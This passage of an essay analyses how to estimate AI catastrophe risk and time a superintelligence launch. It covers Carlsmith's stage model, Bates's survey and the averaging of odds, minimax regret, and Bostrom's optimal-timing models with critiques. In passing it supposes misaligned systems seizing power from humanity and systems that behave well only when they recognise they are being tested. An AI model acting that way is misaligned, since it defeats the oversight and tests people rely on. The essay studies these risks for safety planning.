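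Lifland objected to Carlsmith's question, which was how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe. He would rather ask how likely they are to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. He compares this to a board game, where good players aim for positions from which they will probably win. One such position might be an agreement among the main developers to slow down, with safe AI systems watching for dangerous ones while alignment research continues.

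Lifland thinks asking about avoiding catastrophe leads people to picture one system or group of systems and forget how many developers there could be. As an invented example, suppose ten developers each have a 95% chance of never launching a dangerous system. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them launches one is about 60%.

Carlsmith answered that a forecast of the best final state would have to cover misuse, disappointing futures and dangers unrelated to AI, far more than his report set out to do. But he agreed that it matters whether people reach a state where nobody will deploy systems that take power from humanity. Lifland's question is harder to answer but closer to what someone planning for safety needs to know, because surviving the first few dangerous systems doesn't help much if another developer can deploy one the following year.

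### Are two steps too few?

Carlsmith's report covers only catastrophes that come from misaligned systems seeking power. It leaves out cases where AI gives the wrong people power. Some of those could get worse as alignment improves, because a would-be dictator can make more use of a system that follows orders than one that ignores them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a tradeoff in which a misaligned AGI might take over, while an aligned one would give whoever controls it the means to rule everyone else.

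They think an alignment method could, in principle, reduce the risk of takeover without making misuse easier, but they argue that many current methods probably do make it easier. They recommend making systems more robust, using controls that don't depend on a system's aims and, above all, good governance.

We can add misuse to the two-step picture as a third factor, the chance U that people use the system acceptably, given that somebody has built it and it is aligned:

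Chance of a good outcome by this route = P(C) × P(A|C) × U

Suppose, again with invented figures, that P(C) is 0.6, P(A|C) is 0.5 and U is 0.8. J is then 0.30 and the chance of a good outcome is 0.24. If a new method raises P(A|C) to 0.7 but makes misuse easier, J rises to 0.42, but the chance of a good outcome improves only if U stays above about 0.57. At U = 0.5, it falls to 0.21.

Whether misuse needs its own factor depends on what "aligned" means. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want, so a system that serves a tyrant would count. That system would fail the test used for A, because its aims aren't compatible with human flourishing. A forecaster who has already counted obedience to tyrants as an alignment failure shouldn't count it again under U. U would still have to cover harm that people do with a system whose aims are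 good, for instance by tricking it.

Governance is harder to treat as a stage, because it isn't always a separate requirement. One model of AI risk has three "pillars": technical research, careful decisions by developers, and coordination between them. Success on one can partly make up for weakness on another. If an alignment method adds little expense and obviously works, rivals need little coordination to adopt it, and strong coordination gives researchers longer to find a method. Suppose research and coordination each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding. The chance of safety is then 25% if both are needed and 75% if either is enough. In the second case, counting governance as another required stage would understate the chance of success.

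A more radical criticism is that alignment is the wrong thing to estimate. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that developers have no fixed target because people's values conflict and change, partly in response to AI. The paper also argues that no general procedure can certify that a complex system will meet even a fixed target in every situation, and that if every system did meet it, harm could still come from many systems interacting with one another and with human institutions.

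The best answer to the first two arguments is that A is a much weaker condition than the one Großmann attacks. A doesn't require a system to match anyone's values perfectly, or a proof that the system is safe. People who disagree about a great deal can still agree that aims leading to extinction don't satisfy A. The worst-case mathematical results Großmann cites rule out a method that can check every possible system, but a developer only needs to build one acceptable system and have good evidence that it is acceptable.

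Großmann accepts that restricted problems may be solvable and that many uses don't need perfect behaviour, but replies that rare failures add up. If each use of a system carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a million uses would bring the chance of at least one catastrophe to 63%. This accumulation is a strong reason to demand very high reliability wherever one failure could be fatal. Rare failures are much less of a worry where people can notice and repair them, as they can with most software.

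Großmann's argument that alignment isn't sufficient is harder to answer. He cites a study of organisations made up of AI agents, using models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but followed the ethical principles less well. He acknowledges that neither this study nor the similar ones he cites established that the individual agents were fully aligned to begin with. He also describes harm that involves no bad aims, such as AI making applications and legal filings so easy to produce that they overwhelm offices designed for the amount people can write without it.

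An overwhelmed office can change its rules, though, and a powerful misaligned system might try to stop it, while aligned systems wouldn't. Großmann replies to arguments like this that nobody can identify every catastrophic risk in advance, because small changes can combine and pass a threshold before people notice. If he is right, U should be well below 1 even when nobody means any harm, and J would overstate the chance of a good outcome. P(A|C) would still be just as important, because people are far more likely to repair unexpected damage if their most powerful systems aren't working against them.

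## Averaging over estimates nobody can defend precisely

The highest estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers was almost four million times the lowest. Governments and developers can't put off every decision until the estimates improve, because doing nothing is also a choice, so they have to use rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their position with that of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on and had to use rough probabilities.

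Such a decision can involve three kinds of uncertainty. If you toss a coin you know is fair, you are uncertain only about the outcome. If you took the coin from a bag that includes biased ones, you are also uncertain about the probability of heads. And if the person tossing it might be a conjurer who can make it land either way, your whole model of the toss could be wrong.

The right probability to assign to an AI system being aligned depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as how hard alignment is. A model that lists the stages leading to disaster might also be wrong, because it leaves out a route to disaster or includes a stage that disaster doesn't need.

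### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied how errors in an argument affect the probability it produces. When experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they assume that their argument is sound. The full chance is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

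The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

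A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven shows how easily the chance of such errors can exceed a tiny estimated risk. It estimated the chance of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a flaw, which experts missed for the collider's first five years. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction.

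*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. One physicist had put the chance that the collider would create a dangerous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that confident in a chain of reasoning, so the figure is almost no guide to the actual risk.

Estimates of AI risk are rarely so small. Ord and colleagues note that the correction to a moderately high estimate might only raise it from 10% to 10.001%. But that assumes the argument is very unlikely to be wrong, which is generous for a six-stage argument about technology that doesn't exist yet. If, to use invented figures, there were a 30% chance that Carlsmith's model is badly wrong, and the risk in that case were 20%, his 5% would become 9.5%. The same correction would lower Soares's 77% to 60%. Doubt about a model pulls an extreme estimate towards what the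 forecaster would believe without the model, so such doubt isn't always a reason for more pessimism.

The model may be wrong even with the most cautious inputs. Ord and colleagues recommend adding arguments that don't depend on the original argument. Carlsmith's three-stage check shares too many assumptions with his six stages to count as an independent argument.

### How Bates arrived at 1.6%

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, examines uncertainty about the right probability. He wrote the essay for a contest that the Future Fund, a foundation, ran to test its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds AGI, and said that an argument for 3% would change its plans considerably. Open Philanthropy later gave the essay a third prize in its own contest, but noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the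 winning entries.

Bates began with Carlsmith's stages. He left out feasibility because the fund's question assumed that somebody builds AGI. To exclude misuse, he added a stage in which nobody deliberately gives the system a catastrophic task. He then surveyed 42 people from LessWrong and similar online communities, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Stage, assuming all those above it | Average answer |
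|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to take power from roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
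| Product | 18.7% |

When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average answer was 23.2%, so the stages alone didn't make people much more optimistic.

He then ran a simulation to account for the disagreement behind these averages. It picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six stages, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord had used the same method to study why people have found no alien civilisations.

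The results are lopsided because a low answer changes a product more than a high one does. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. Just over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or more. The ordinary mean was 9.65%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds.

### What the geometric mean does

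The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 1% means odds of 1/99. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. For these two, it is about 0.1005, which is a probability of 9.1%. The ordinary mean of 1% and 50% is 25.5%.

Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean because the arithmetic mean barely distinguishes 99% from 99.99%, although the odds differ by a factor of about a hundred. He thought the whole distribution mattered more than any average.

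The choice of average still accounts for his striking headline. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are two stages, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The overall risk is then equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. Three of these four results are below 10%, but their ordinary mean is 25%, which is also the product of the two stages' 50% averages. The geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%.

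So independent uncertainty about each stage makes the distribution lopsided without changing the overall chance. In Bates's data, multiplying the ordinary averages of the six stages gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%. He got 18.7% by multiplying the averages in his table, which are geometric means of odds, and 1.6% by multiplying first and then taking the geometric mean. The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from when he averaged, so it doesn't show that people had overlooked some source of safety.

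Mixing different people's answers also removes the covariance between stages, because the simulation can combine a pessimist's answer for one stage with other people's answers for the rest. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean to 2.3%. These higher figures are better if the covariance reflects a real connection between the stages, such as AI being hard to control at every stage, which the simulation should preserve. There is less reason to preserve the covariance if it reflects only some people's pessimistic temperament.

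The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% for each stage, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

### A test with burning houses

Bates explained his view with an example about faulty wiring, which can also be used to test the two averages. Suppose a bad electrician called Smith wired half of the 200 houses in a neighbourhood. Each of Smith's houses has a 50% chance of burning down this year, and each of the others has a 1% chance. You own one of the houses but don't know who wired it.

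On average, 50 of Smith's houses and one of the others will burn down. That is 51 out of 200, or 25.5%, which is the ordinary mean. An insurer who charged 9.1% of each house's value would collect enough to replace about 18 houses, and would soon go bankrupt.

There is only one future with advanced AI, so nobody can count outcomes the way they could count fires. But the calculation is the same. A decision-maker who gives equal weight to a world with a 1% risk and a world with a 50% risk faces an overall risk of 25.5%, the average of the two. Using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.1%, means giving the dangerous world less weight than the decision-maker thinks it deserves. If the safer world had no risk at all, the geometric mean would be zero, even with a 50% chance of living in the dangerous one.

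Bates describes his results as the chances of living in worlds with different levels of risk. On that reading, the overall risk is 9.65%, or 17.3% if each person's answers are kept together. Both are well above the 3% that would have changed the Future Fund's plans.

### When geometric pooling is defensible

Pooling several people's opinions is a different problem, because each opinion is evidence, not a description of a separate possible world. If an informed person has a good reason to say 0.1%, taking the ordinary mean of that and an outsider's 10% loses most of the information. The result is about 5% whether the informed person says 0.1% or 0.01%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

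*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean even here. (Averaging log odds means taking the geometric mean of odds.) Its strongest argument is that probabilities pooled separately with the geometric mean may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Geometric pooling gives every outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The same could happen with the three branches of the outcome tree.

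People can rescale the figures so that they add up to 100%. The essay's objection is that the answer for one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others. This is a nuisance, but forecasters can mostly avoid it by deciding on the full list of outcomes before they pool any estimates.

A reader of the essay gave a good example in favour of geometric pooling. In it, several experts watch the same evidence build up, but each stops at a random time and reports a probability. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, so extreme answers should get extra weight. The geometric mean did better than the ordinary mean in the reader's simulations. It also did slightly better on about 850 resolved questions at the forecasting site Metaculus, with an average squared error of 0.116, against 0.122 for the ordinary mean.

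This record is a good reason to use geometric pooling for many forecasts by informed people on ordinary questions. It is much less helpful for human extinction, where nobody can check which forecasters were right. The method is also most fragile when answers are extreme. The lowest and highest estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers were 0.00002% and 77%. Pooling the odds of those two geometrically gives 0.08%, while their ordinary mean is 38.5%. If the lowest estimate had been 0.002%, the geometric result would be ten times as high, at 0.8%, and the ordinary mean would hardly change. Few people can tell a chance of one in five million from one in 50,000 by intuition.

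Sometimes neither average works. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, find separate evidence against a claim and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence favours the claim being false by three to one, so the combined evidence favours it being false by nine to one, and the right answer is 10%. If they had both started at 10% and separate evidence had raised each of them to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. To combine their estimates, you have to know where the experts started and whether their evidence overlaps.

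Context matters in the same way when one person disagrees with everyone else. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the tenth is almost certainly confused. But if the ten gave those same estimates for the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence, the tenth may be the only one who looked the sequence up and found it in a common virus.

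### Different worlds, different plans

No house in the wiring example has the average risk of 25.5%. Bates is right that this matters for planning, because you would replace the wiring if you knew Smith had done it and leave it alone if you knew he hadn't.

Suppose each house is worth 100 units, and new wiring costs 10 and reduces the risk of fire to 1%. Doing nothing costs an average of 25.5 units per house. Rewiring every house costs 11, including losses from the remaining fires. If an inspector could identify Smith's houses, owners would rewire only those, and the average cost would fall to 6. An inspection is therefore worth up to 5 units, because the best plan differs between the two kinds of house.

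Bates suggests that if the risk from AI is high, people might give up much of AGI's economic benefit for safety. If it is low, they might treat it more like the risk of natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. He recommends spending much more on finding out which is the case, and thinks the most informative question is whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over.

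That advice doesn't depend on the 1.6%, and it is the most useful part of his essay. But his survey can't show how valuable such research would be, because the spread of answers only shows how much people disagree. Two forecasters might both give alignment a 50% chance, one believing that the outcome depends on accidents nobody can foresee, and the other that alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. Research could help the second forecaster a great deal and the first hardly at all, but their survey answers would be the same.

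Bates also kept the list of stages fixed, and said that uncertainty about the model needed a separate essay. His "low-risk worlds" depend partly on the conjunctive model. If he had instead listed the requirements for safety, the same simulation would have made safety look unlikely in most worlds.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who can't defend a single number can give a range, and one way to find it is to ask which bets they would take. Someone who would bet on an event at a price of 1% and against it at 10%, but at no price in between, seems to think its chance is somewhere in that range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* warns that they might instead be refusing the bets in between for fear that the other side knows more.

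Suppose P(C) is between 0.6 and 0.95, and P(A|C) is between 0.1 and 0.8. (These ranges are also invented.) Then J is between 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06, and 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. The chance of a misaligned system, P(C) × (1 − P(A|C)), is between 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, and 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

The range for J is so wide because it includes every combination of the two inputs. If a high P(C) goes with a low P(A|C), as in the race and calm worlds, J is 0.48 at one end and about 0.10 at the other.

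Wide ranges can still settle some decisions. If a safety measure is worth adopting whenever the chance of a misaligned system is above 5%, people who accept these ranges should adopt it, because the ranges imply a chance of at least 12%. They don't need to agree on a best guess. If the measure is worth adopting only above 40%, the range doesn't settle the decision, and they need another way to choose.

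### Choosing by the worst regret

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. One rule for such cases, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given world is how much worse it does there than the best option does.

In this example, a developer can launch a system now or wait and do more safety work. The figures are invented, and success means the launch goes well.

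| | Success in an easy world | Success in a hard world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Wait | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Waiting does 0.05 worse than launching in the easy world, but launching does 0.40 worse than waiting in the hard world. Minimax regret therefore favours waiting, and the developer doesn't have to estimate how likely each world is.

The main objection is that the rule ignores probabilities even when people know something about them. It would still favour waiting if the easy world were 99.9% likely, although launching would then succeed about 90% of the time and waiting only 85%. It can also give far-fetched possibilities too much influence. Suppose there is a third world in which a careless rival launches first if the developer waits, so that launching now succeeds with probability 0.6 and waiting with 0.1. The largest regret from waiting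 becomes 0.5, and the rule switches to launching now, however unlikely the third world is.

Ord and colleagues faced a related objection, that their reasoning might forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out that this would destroy the world. They answered that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two dangers cancel out. That answer compares probabilities, which minimax regret doesn't do. Anyone using minimax regret must therefore make a rough judgement of probability when deciding which worlds are plausible enough to include.

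It is often better to work out the probability of the easy world, q, above which launching now has the higher expected chance of success. Launching gains 0.05 × q and loses 0.40 × (1 − q), so q must be more than 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. People who put q at 30% and people who put it at 80% can then agree to wait without settling their disagreement. Someone who puts q at 95% would launch, but this would raise the expected chance of success by less than three percentage points.

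The threshold is only as reliable as the success rates in the table. If waiting raised the chance of success in the hard world to 0.15 instead of 0.50, launching now would be more likely to succeed whenever the easy world was more than 50% likely.

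## When launching or waiting is worth the risk

The developer in the last example would lose little by waiting. In reality, about 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so a long wait also risks lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares a launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Postponing the operation makes sense only if surgeons are improving quickly enough.

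Bostrom's models take a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might exist later, and he leaves that analysis for future work. The choice between these views matters more than almost any other input.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

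(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold is so high because a successful launch would give people 35 times as many years as they stand to lose. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The 97% figure also depends on everyone getting the longer life, which one reader doubted in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If only one person in ten got it and the rest still had 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 77%.

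Here x is the chance of extinction, not the chance of misalignment. Bostrom notes that a misaligned system might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%. But another commenter pointed out that the model includes no outcome worse than death. If a few powerful people aligned the system to themselves and kept everyone else in permanent servitude, a longer life would make things worse for those in servitude.

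### How long to wait

Waiting becomes worthwhile if safety work lowers the launch risk in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that it lowers the risk by the same proportion every year, and finds that life expectancy is highest when people launch after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

years, where ln is the natural logarithm and

- p0 is the launch risk today;
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk (if the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g));
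- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025;
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Then r is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 2.68, and its logarithm is 0.987. Dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the launch risk will be about 19%, and 21% of the people alive at the start will have died of other causes. Life expectancy at the start is about 910 years under this plan, compared with 700 years for an immediate launch.

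Waiting 9.4 years is best because, after that, another year of delay does more harm than good. In the first year, waiting lowers the launch risk by five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die that year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points. Later, each year removes less risk, and a larger share of the people who die would have survived a launch. At 9.4 years, the gain and the loss are both about two points a year.

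| Yearly fall in launch risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

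(The LessWrong version has 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year. The formula gives 31.4, and a commenter who recoded the model found the same mistake.)

The best wait is short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and there is no point in waiting when the work achieves almost nothing. The best wait is longest when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. So two people who agree that the risk today is 80% could still disagree about whether to wait, if one of them thinks safety research is making almost no progress.

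### Discounting and caution

In the basic model, a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, and the threshold for launching now instead of never drops from 97% to 44%.

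Discounting can also favor an earlier launch. If life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, impatient people want the improvement sooner. The next table shows the best wait for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Yearly discount rate | Life afterwards is equally good | Life afterwards is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
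| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

People may also be averse to risk. Few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the toss would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom represents this by making each extra year worth less the more years a person already has. With his middle setting, which he bases on studies of how people value length of life, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. This lengthens the wait in the table from 6.7 years to 8.4.

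This is a fairly small change, and people still accept a large risk at launch. When safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, people in the risk-averse version launch at a risk of about 21%, whether they started from 50% or 99%. If the risk halves every year, they launch at about 4%. On these assumptions, even quite cautious people who count only their own lives would accept a far higher chance of extinction than anyone would tolerate from a power station.

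### A pause once the system exists

So far the models assume that people could launch today and that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom next separates the years before anyone has the system from the deployment pause that may follow. During the pause, researchers can test the real system, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with the research, so he expects a "safety windfall" followed by diminishing returns:

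| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% |

Suppose the system is five years away, the launch risk would be 50% today, and safety work reduces it by 10% a year until the system exists. The risk is then about 30% when the pause begins, 21% after the first stage and 15% after the second. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending just as progress slows.

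Most pauses in Bostrom's results last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because that is when he assumed safety progress would slow down. The model is useful for showing that a pause should end when it stops producing much safety. It isn't independent evidence that the right length is months or a few years, since nobody has measured how large the early safety gains would be or how long they would last.

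If people can also choose how fast to build the system, then in the model, speeding up is often the best choice. In the same five-year scenario, with a risk of 20% today, the best plan is to build the system at once, if that were possible, then pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. Letting the five years pass and then pausing for under four months would bring the risk down to 8.2%, but the launch would come four years later. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly until the system exists and then be ready to slow down.

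The case for hurrying towards the system is much weaker than the case for pausing late. In the model, researchers get the same windfall whether they had five years to prepare for it or none. But if alignment needs serial work, or if a pause mainly helps builders who prepared for it long before, hurrying would also shrink the windfall that makes it attractive. The case for a late pause depends only on researchers learning more from the real system than from its predecessors.

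Bostrom warns that the models don't support any particular policy by themselves, and lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban on training, AI could advance suddenly once the ban ended. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause while it is ahead, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says current leads are a few months, shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his model.

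### Letting test results decide

A fixed pause makes less sense if researchers can find out how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's testing model, the system's initial launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 40% risk has a 40% chance of failing the test.

By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. The decision-maker should lower that estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to 64% if it fails. The model therefore produces a rule for responding to test results rather than a launch date.

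In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the average risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. That can still be an improvement, because people launch systems that are probably safe enough instead of delaying them. The gains are small, at most about 4% of expected value, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent tests that reveal little.

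The model leaves out systems that behave well only because they recognise that they are being tested. If the most dangerous systems passed as often as the safest ones, the decision-maker would learn nothing from the results, and relying on them would make an early launch of a dangerous system more likely. The decision-maker also has to be willing to act on a failed test, which Bostrom calls crucial.

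### Counting humanity instead of individuals

On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is that humanity might go extinct from some other cause before it has superintelligence to protect it. Individual deaths are no longer the main concern, since other people are born. Bostrom cites a minimal model that Binder published in 2021 of the tradeoff between this background risk and the risk of the launch itself. The best moment to launch is when the chance of a successful launch is growing at the same proportional rate as the background risk reduces humanity's chance of survival.

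If the launch risk falls at a steady rate, Bostrom's formula still applies with two changes. The yearly death rate m0 becomes the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and m1 becomes zero because the model assumes that a successful launch ends that danger. If this chance is 0.1% a year, a figure chosen for illustration, and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 38 years instead of 9.4.

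| | Best date for people alive now | Best date for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss while waiting | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Wait | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| Risk at launch | 19% | 0.9% |
| Today's people who die while waiting | 21% | 61% |
| Average life expectancy of today's people | 910 years | 565 years |
| Chance that humanity survives | 81% | 95% |

The facts about AI are the same in both columns. Choosing the earlier date lowers humanity's chance of survival by 14 percentage points and adds about 345 years to the life expectancy of people alive today. Alignment research cannot settle whether that trade is worth making.

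The 38-year figure is sensitive to the background risk. It falls to 17 years at a risk of 1% a year and rises to about 60 at 0.01%. But a constant background risk, however small, eventually makes extinction certain. Any chance of a successful launch is better than that, so waiting forever is never the best choice in Binder's model, even if launching is extremely dangerous.

The same reasoning shows why the people who decide may launch too early for everyone else. A government that fears for its own survival might put its background risk at 1% a year. With safety improving by 10% a year, it would launch once the risk from launching fell below 8.7%, while humanity would do better to wait until that risk was below 1%. If a new technique cut the risk from launching from 12% to 6%, the government would launch at once.

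Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which concluded that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. If the future could last a billion years, for example, a thousand-year delay would use up only a millionth of it. Reducing the chance of extinction by more than one in a million would then justify the delay, provided nothing else went wrong in the meantime.

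The economist Charles Jones studied a somewhat different choice in 2024. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over ten years and 33% over forty. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If AI also reduces death rates, the planner accepts much more risk, because longer lives remain valuable to people who are already rich.

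Many people's values probably lie between the two columns of the table. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people who care only about their own life expectancy would wait eight months and could expect to live 1,120 years. People who accept 1,008 years instead can wait 11 years, when the launch risk is about 6% rather than the 19% it was at eight months. In every case the commenter tried, giving up 10% allowed a wait of at least four years. So even modest concern for later generations removes most of the case for an immediate launch.

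### Whose preferences count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI but finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects first that it leaves out future people. He accepts that Bostrom states this limit openly, but thinks doing so lets Bostrom argue for haste and then disown the conclusions. Bostrom told critics on LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views.

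Critics in that discussion replied that the paper often leaves out the condition, for instance when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on one moral view. They have a point about the wording. Working out what a view implies is ordinary philosophy, but a reader who remembers only the surgery analogy would underestimate how much the conclusion depends on that view.

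Commenters also disagreed about what people value. One argued that people have fewer children than they used to and that politics is mostly about the living, and cited a survey in which people, asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends so long as everyone alive now dies happy. The rerun with a 10% sacrifice suggests that this distinction is enough to change the timing by years.

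Häggström also objects that the paper reduces people's preferences to their own well-being. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Some of that reluctance might come from doubting that they would live that long. But it can't all be a mistake about life expectancy, because people can reasonably want their children to grow up, or the world to go on, more than they want centuries of extra life. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since people love their parents as well as their children, but this leaves out people who aren't born yet.

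**Consent** is the hardest of Häggström's objections to reconcile with the surgery comparison. A patient decides about his own surgery, but a launch would affect everyone. Häggström thinks requiring unanimous agreement would amount to a ban, but he would ask for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a cost-benefit analysis can inform a decision no matter who makes it.

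Consent matters because, in these models, no launch date is best for everyone. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years to live and 12.7 years for someone with sixty. Launching after four months would expose the younger person to a risk of nearly 50% for the benefit of people with less time left, while waiting 12.7 years would mean that most people with ten years left died before the launch.

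Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the idea that life beyond about 70 adds little value. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how large a risk they would impose on their grandchildren.

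### A gamble with everyone's life

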